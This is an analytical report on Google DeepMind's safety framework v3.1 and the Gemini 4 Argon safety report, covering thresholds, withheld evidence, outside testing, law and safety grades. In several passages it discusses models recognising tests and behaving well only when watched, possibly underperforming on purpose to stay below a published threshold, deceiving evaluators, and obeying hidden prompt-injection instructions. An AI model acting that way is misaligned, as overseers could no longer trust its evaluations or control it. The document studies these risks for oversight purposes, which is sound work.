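Google DeepMind allows itself to accept that risk if it shows that safeguards have reduced the danger enough, or if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it harmful. The second option relies on the claim that the model would not do harm, which is much harder to support with tests than the claim that it cannot. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

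The reviewer in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* thought this might be the most important tracked level to get right but found its definition "notably vague". The framework does not specify which evaluations would show that a model has reached that level.

The higher security standard, Security Level 2+, also gives Google more to demonstrate. Examples of the added measures include:

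- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access;
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering;
- exercises that simulate well-resourced attackers;
- a team that can respond to incidents at any hour.

Google recommends this standard for the critical levels for weapons, hacking and manipulation, but doesn't commit to meeting it. Google may also judge its security adequate if that security matches what others apply to similar models.

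Google also made a less visible change to how it describes its safety buffer. In 2025 it described its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, but in the glossary of version 3.1 it says it sets them "marginally earlier". The new phrase describes a much thinner buffer, though Google may not have moved any threshold.

### The Argon release and its verdicts

Google announced Argon on 30 September and gave it first to trusted cyber defenders. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), these defenders and Google's own teams were to get a version without guardrails against hacking. Google also took part in a voluntary process that gives the US government access to models before release.

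The safety report followed on 13 October, alongside the wider release and a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Most users therefore got the model and its safety results together, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro users had to wait 34 days for the results.

Vetted defenders had the model for almost two weeks before the report came out. Such a release may qualify for the lighter treatment that low-risk releases get under version 3.1 of the framework, but the safety of a model with its guardrails off depends entirely on who has access.

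The summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which thezvi quotes, reports "a significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models and names three thresholds.

| Area | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Under the alert threshold | Cannot rule out approaching the critical level, for biological information |
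| Hacking | Over the alert threshold, below the critical level | Cannot rule out approaching the critical level |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Under the alert threshold for the older misalignment levels | Cannot rule out approaching the new tracked level |
| Manipulation | Under the alert threshold | Not among the thresholds named |
| Automated AI research | Under the alert threshold | Not among the thresholds named |

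The word "approaching" makes the hacking verdict hard to interpret. The Gemini 3 Pro report included a label for models that Google could not rule out "being at" a critical level. A model that may only be approaching a critical level sounds more like one that has passed an alert threshold, and Gemini models had been past the alert threshold for hacking since 2025. If that is all Google meant, the finding is hardly new.

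But Google also wrote that it had introduced safeguards in response to the gains, which suggests a larger change. The difference matters in practice because a model that has only passed an alert needs no safety case. thezvi called the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

The biology finding is easier to interpret as a real change. In the February card, Google again relied on the safety buffer. Eight months later, it could not rule out that Argon was close to the critical level. This suggests that models can cross most of the buffer in less than a year. It does not refute the buffer argument, because Google tested Argon before the wide release and may have tested other models in between.

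### What the longer report adds

The Gemini 3 Pro report covered all its subjects in 25 pages. In the Argon report, weapons alone take up about 12 pages, with separate sections for the threat models, the assessment against the critical level, the assessment against the tracked level, outside testing, and the possibility that the model noticed the tests or underperformed on purpose. Hacking takes up about 7 pages and manipulation about 15.

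The eight pages on safeguard tests are a more important addition. For Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, Google described the safeguards but didn't say how often they fail. In the Argon report, one part is about coverage, which usually means how many of the dangerous requests the safeguards recognise. Another is about jailbreaks, including how Google rates their severity.

Readers need both kinds of result to judge the risk that remains. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards recognise 95% of dangerous requests and that an attacker can get round them on 2% of those. About 6.9% of dangerous requests then succeed. Stopping every jailbreak would only lower that to 5%, because the safeguards never recognise the remaining requests.

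If each request succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who needs many answers is less likely to get them all than to get one. But a jailbreak that works once may keep working, so the chance of getting all the answers could be close to the chance of getting the first. This is why a severity rating is useful as well as a success rate.

Google also listed, in about three pages, the key assumptions behind its broader assessment of whether it could lose control of its models. Critics of the earlier safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent months working out which of its assumptions mattered. With the new list, readers can start by asking whether each assumption is true.

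### Two arguments about automated AI research

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google inferred from RE-Bench alone that the model could not substantially speed up AI progress. For Argon, Google also made what it called a holistic assessment of how far AI has automated research at Google DeepMind. It reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, but said that AI is starting to automate some components of the work, while people remain involved.

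Version 3.1 of the framework explains why Google thinks its own experience is good evidence of whether a model speeds up AI research. Google tests conservatively for weapons and hacking risks because outsiders may try harder than its testers to draw out dangerous abilities. It does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does at AI research, so it reasons that if its own researchers have not sped up much, the model probably isn't enabling anyone else to do so.

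This argument fits the acceleration level better than the RE-Bench one did, because that level concerns what has already happened in real research, and a benchmark gives only indirect evidence of that. The new argument also allows for partial automation, which the Gemini 3 Pro argument left out.

The same evidence is less useful for judging the automation level, which concerns whether a model can do all the work of a research team. People may remain involved because managers want them to check the results. Their presence shows that Google has not handed the work over, but it is weaker evidence that the model could not do it. A test like RE-Bench is still useful for that question, and the Argon report keeps a separate assessment against the critical levels.

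The acceleration finding also depends on Google's estimate of how fast the same people would have worked without AI but with the same computing power, which is hard to determine. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because the records of researchers' work are internal. To assess the finding, they also need to know what Google counts as "significant".

In its product announcements, Google claims that Argon increased code submissions by AI agents by more than 35% and helped the Chrome team finish months of work in weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*. Two weeks after Argon's wide release, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. In Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, says the company's researchers and models are working together "to advance capabilities faster".

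These claims do not contradict the report. Reorganising a browser's code is software engineering, which is only part of AI research. Some other work Google advertised, such as AI agents rewriting more than 800,000 lines of an operating system kernel, was still going through audits and review when Argon was announced. But Google sells its models partly on speed, so it has an interest in a high bar for "significant", and it chose that bar itself.

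### thezvi's objections

thezvi welcomed the length of the report, writing "This is The Way", and he did not think Argon dangerous enough to raise major alarms. His complaint was that the details were often the wrong ones. He wrote that he often met scores and results where "I had no way to tell what they meant".

A longer document can still leave results unclear. For instance, hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact, fell by more than two thirds, but this is hard to interpret without a starting rate, like the relative figures in the Gemini 2.5 Pro cards. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico cites a more useful, absolute rate from Google's tests, in which Argon obeyed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails 0.7% of the time. That rate still depends on how clever the test attacks were.

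He also accused Google of "spin" in its choice of comparisons. He said Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought the clearest case was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

There could be an innocent reason for the choice of comparison model, since 3.8 Flash was the newest model, 3.1 Pro was the closest in type, and Google may not have run every test on both. Google could address the accusation by printing both columns wherever the results exist. The choice matters less for the critical capability levels, because a model's performance relative to its predecessor doesn't determine whether it is safe to release.

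thezvi's objection to holistic assessments goes deeper. A company runs many tests and then decides how the whole picture looks. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one whose leaders only want to appear safe. Google's decisions had seemed reasonable to him so far, as had those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but "no one is willing to commit to anything".

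The stealth results are hard to interpret without judgement, and that judgement is hard to trust. thezvi reports that Argon recognised tests much more often than earlier models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results. In one example he quotes, the model rejected the idea of hijacking a compiler, a program that translates code, because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon behaved well partly because it imagined researchers reading about it, so Google cannot easily tell from such a transcript what the model would do if it thought nobody was watching.

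### What the law requires Google to publish or file

Google now has a legal duty to publish, in addition to its voluntary promises. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger the public. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

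The law defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Google's critical levels contain no such figures.

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card appeared after these duties began and contains no statement about outside testers of that model. The law may have required one, depending on whether the model counted as new or substantially modified and whether a reference to the earlier report would be enough.

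Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to file a model report with the EU's AI Office before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. In the report, they must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

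These rules seem to have influenced the Argon report. Its title echoes the "safety and security model reports" in METR's (2025) template framework, an earlier version of which followed a draft of the EU code. Version 3.1 of Google's framework also uses terms from the template, such as "risk acceptance determination" and "post-market monitoring". The GovAI reviewer thought the new structure made it easier to see how Google puts its legal obligations into practice, and tentatively welcomed Google's decision not to follow Anthropic and OpenAI in writing a separate compliance document.

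Google gave a different reason for the longer report. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it wrote that capabilities were advancing quickly and that handling the risks responsibly "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public". In version 3.1, Google cites Anthropic's SB 53 framework in a footnote but does not present its own rules as a way to comply with any law.

Gemini 4 Carbon will show how far the new practice extends. Google says Carbon uses the same safety measures as Argon and reports that it scores 71% on a test of repairing security flaws, against Argon's 68%. A copy of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page from 23 November lists a card for Argon but none for Carbon.

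## What did Google leave out, and what could outsiders check?

Google DeepMind says on its safety page that readers can see "the full results" of its evaluations. It published many scores for the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models, and outsiders could rerun some of the tests. But it withheld much of what they would need to check the verdicts, including the alert thresholds, how much harm it counts as "severe" and the outside testers' reports. The only reason it gave was preventing misuse, which justifies keeping attack scenarios secret but explains few of the other gaps.

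### What Google withheld

| Withheld | Models | Conclusion readers cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the alert thresholds | All | That a model was under a threshold, and by how much |
| Attack scenarios for weapons, with results for each stage | All | That the model gives too little help at the stages where attackers usually fail |
| Size of harm that counts as "severe" | Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | That any help with weapons or hacking adds less harm than that |
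| Full findings of outside testers, and in most documents their names | All | That the testers' results agreed with Google's |
| Internal safety case | Deep Think | That the safeguards reduced the weapons risk enough for release |
| Analysis that followed the August warning | Deep Think | That the model was below the weapons level after all |
| Who approved the release, and on what reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | That someone with the power to refuse had weighed the evidence |

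In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind credited the outside tests to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one group or several tested the model in each area. It wrote that the findings "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and reducing risk. Those findings included a substantial tendency to deceive in certain circumstances, so readers have good reason to want to see the original findings.

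Google only outlined its reasons for releasing Gemini 3 Pro. It said that the model had reached no critical level and that this met the framework's criteria for accepting risk. It did not say who had approved the launch.

In his review of the Gemini 3 Pro report, thezvi complained that Google cited a laboratory trial but did not share the results, "not even the ones for Gemini 2.5". The trial's organisers published them three months later, without Google's help. Google controls whether most of the other missing items are published.

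### What outsiders could rerun

RE-Bench is the easiest test to repeat because its tasks are public. Google described its setup for Gemini 3 Pro in enough detail to copy, including its use of METR's supporting software with minimal changes. The runs total at most 240 hours, which a well-funded research group could probably manage. Outsiders can also examine the published stealth and situational awareness challenges.

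The hacking tests became harder to check in November 2025. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind still reported scores on its older suite, which took its easy challenges from a published benchmark and its medium ones from a public code repository. For Gemini 3 Pro, it based its hacking verdict only on private challenges, which outsiders cannot run. Watchorn and Frederiksen noted that Google had updated both the benchmarks and the definition of the level before releasing the model, which also makes the verdict harder to compare with earlier ones.

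Outsiders who rerun a test have to use the public model, with its refusals and filters, whereas Google tested Deep Think's capabilities without the safeguards it later added for weapons risks. An outsider who got a lower score than Google would therefore learn little, because the model might have refused to try. A higher score would be much more informative, since it would suggest that Google had underestimated the model.

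Outsiders can also work out rough limits for some of the secret thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench and stayed under the threshold, so the threshold must be higher than 1.27 if Google measures it by the average. For hacking, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the threshold after solving 4 of the 12 hard challenges, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved one and apparently stayed below. If the threshold is simply a number of hard challenges, it was between two and four in early 2025. These limits assume a fixed numerical threshold, which Google does not commit to in its current framework. They also don't show how far a threshold is from the critical level above it, and the safety-buffer argument depends on that distance.

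### Does preventing misuse justify the gaps?

Google DeepMind gave its reason in the Deep Think card: "To prevent misuse, we are not disclosing the details of these threat models". This statement covers only the weapons threat models. In November, Google withheld the scenarios again without repeating the reason.

Google has a strong reason to withhold its attack scenarios. Each one sets out the steps of an attack, marks where attackers usually fail and records where the model helped. Someone planning an attack could use a scenario to decide what to ask a model and to guess where Google concentrates its filters. Google could still publish the number of scenarios, the number of stages in each and how often its experts found any uplift, because none of those figures describes a step of an attack.

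**Threshold on a public benchmark.** Suppose Google begins a closer assessment when a model averages 1.5 on RE-Bench. Publishing that threshold would not help anyone build a weapon, break into a network or automate research. But later models learn from published text, and one that knew the threshold might deliberately score below it. Google did not raise this risk in either document. It could reduce the risk by publishing each threshold only after replacing it.

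Google publishes how many of its private hacking challenges each model solves, but not the number that triggers a warning to its staff. The published scores would be far more useful than that threshold to an attacker choosing a model.

**Size of "severe" harm.** A figure in deaths or dollars describes no method of attack, and California has written such figures into law.

Google gave TIME the names of three outside testers in August 2025, so the names cannot be very sensitive. A full report of the testers' findings on weapons would contain the same dangerous detail as the scenarios, but a report on deception or political persuasion would contain much less.

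**Safety case.** A complete safety case would probably record which attacks get past the filters and what the monitoring misses, which could help an attacker. The risk of misuse is therefore a reason to withhold those weak points, but not the structure of the safety case. Google later included coverage and jailbreak results in its Argon report, so it evidently thinks it can publish some of this information safely.

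**The release decision.** Attackers gain nothing from knowing which committee approved Gemini 3 Pro or whether any member objected.

### Other reasons Google may have had

Google may want to keep its test questions private so that it can reuse them. In the Deep Think card, it said that it keeps the prompts for its assurance evaluations away from the model team "to prevent overfitting", where a model learns to do well on a particular test without improving in general. Those evaluations check ordinary content rules, but the same reasoning applies to weapons questions and hacking challenges. It doesn't justify hiding the pass mark, though, because a developer cannot train a model on a pass mark.

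Commercial secrecy is also a plausible reason. The framework's disclosure clause exempts confidential and proprietary information, and competitors might infer from the threshold for automated research how close Google thinks its models are to doing that work. But Google did not claim commercial secrecy for any item in the table, and a definition of severe harm seems unlikely to be a trade secret.

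Google called its results on the 13 newer hacking challenges preliminary and said it hoped "to report more details", but its Gemini 3.1 Pro card three months later included no scores from those challenges.

Google may also have wanted to keep its options open, since it can move an unpublished threshold without anyone outside noticing. The evidence is circumstantial. Google's rules allow it to raise an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, and Google reworded the weapons level between the August warning and the November verdict. In his review, thezvi cited an evaluation by Gemini 3 itself and broadly agreed with it. By his account, the model's answer was that the report's cautious language masked the change, and that Google's decision was "scientifically defensible but structurally risky".

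### Google's answers about its outside testers

Google disclosed more about outside testing in a questionnaire than in its own documents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year and surveys them first. In its answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers, the same three groups it had named to TIME for Gemini 2.5. It did not name the UK AI Security Institute, which it had told Fortune was involved in its safety checks.

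The answers show how the testing works:

- Testers had continuous access before release for between two and three weeks at most.
- They used the model with the filters for their own subject switched off, and with higher but still limited quotas.
- Google paid them, and said it had measures to ensure that payment did not depend on their conclusions.
- Google did not log or keep their prompts and the model's answers unless they agreed to share them.
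- Google published its own summaries of their findings and had the final say over the content.

Under these conditions, the outside tests may have understated what the model can do, because switching off the filters does not remove refusal training. At OpenAI and Meta, the highest level of access was a "helpful-only" or base model, without refusal training. The EU's code of practice, which Google has signed, lists access to the version with the fewest safeguards as an example of adequate access.

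Like Google, OpenAI controls what appears in its own documents, but it told the Institute that some testers may publish separately after a review. Google listed no such arrangement, so its final say matters more. When Google reports that outside results are "consistent" with its own, readers usually have only its summary to go on. None of this suggests that Google misreported the findings, but a tester who disagreed with a summary might have no easy way to say so.

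### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Institute collects evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. A panel of seven academics and governance experts grades each company from A to F against a fixed standard rather than its competitors. The reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averages their grades. The summer 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June, so it covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and draws on the Gemini 3 Pro report but includes nothing about Argon.

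| Area | Indicators | Google DeepMind's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | C− |
| Information sharing | 10 | B− |
| Overall | 37 | C (2.01 of a possible 4.3) |

Google came third of nine companies, behind Anthropic with 2.66 and OpenAI with 2.28. The risk-assessment grade is the closest thing to a grade for the Gemini documents themselves. Its six indicators are:

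- tests of dangerous capabilities;
- how thoroughly a company draws out a model's abilities in those tests;
- trials of uplift with human participants;
- independent review of the company's own tests;
- outside testing before release;
- rewards for people who report vulnerabilities.

Anthropic and OpenAI also got a C+ in this area, but the Institute said Google's model cards were "slightly behind" theirs in detail. Reviewers criticised the lack of a formal audit. The Institute also recommended that Google set measurable thresholds, and said it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

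The index is a limited check on Gemini's safety. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful. The index also grades whole companies, and its overall score includes matters unrelated to the Gemini documents, such as military contracts and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

The Institute seems to have been generous in at least one entry, which credits Google with describing all the changes it made to the model after the final round of safety tests. The Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't describe those changes. It states only that the final version showed no "material capability change" from the one Google had tested.

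A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave Google a C− (1.76). The Institute's announcement, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), listed risk assessment among the areas where "dangerous gaps" remained across the industry. Google had a C by December 2025, when the top three companies all scored C+ or C, according to Fortune (2025). The Institute has since changed some indicators and added a reviewer, so the rise from 1.76 to 2.01 is only weak evidence that Google's reporting improved.

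### The missing uplift trial

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed "None" for Google under human uplift trials. Anthropic was the only one of the seven companies it assessed with a trial listed. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

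The finding about Google was fair given what Google had published by then. In November, Google cited a laboratory trial that was much larger than Anthropic's and tested practical work instead of planning, but it did not cover the model Google was releasing. In the 2026 edition, the Institute recorded no trial for Gemini 3.1 Pro and concluded that none of the nine companies had run one on the flagship models it assessed.

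### Independent review

The Institute defines independent review as outside experts checking both the accuracy of a company's tests and its interpretation of the results. It found no mention of such a review for any of the nine companies. Outside testers run their own tests instead of examining how Google reached its verdict.

Independent researchers who reviewed the documents could see only what Google published. Stein-Perlman, and Reed and colleagues, could tell that Google had named no result that would have changed its conclusion, but not whether it had set one internally.

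An auditor with confidential access could find out, and a law in Illinois may soon require one. According to the Institute's summary of the law, SB 315, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law, and must post a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor could then read the weapons evidence without the public seeing it, which would remove much of the conflict between openness and preventing misuse. But the auditor would check whether a company has met its legal obligations, including those under its own framework. The auditor could therefore confirm that Google had applied its alert thresholds without determining whether they were low enough.
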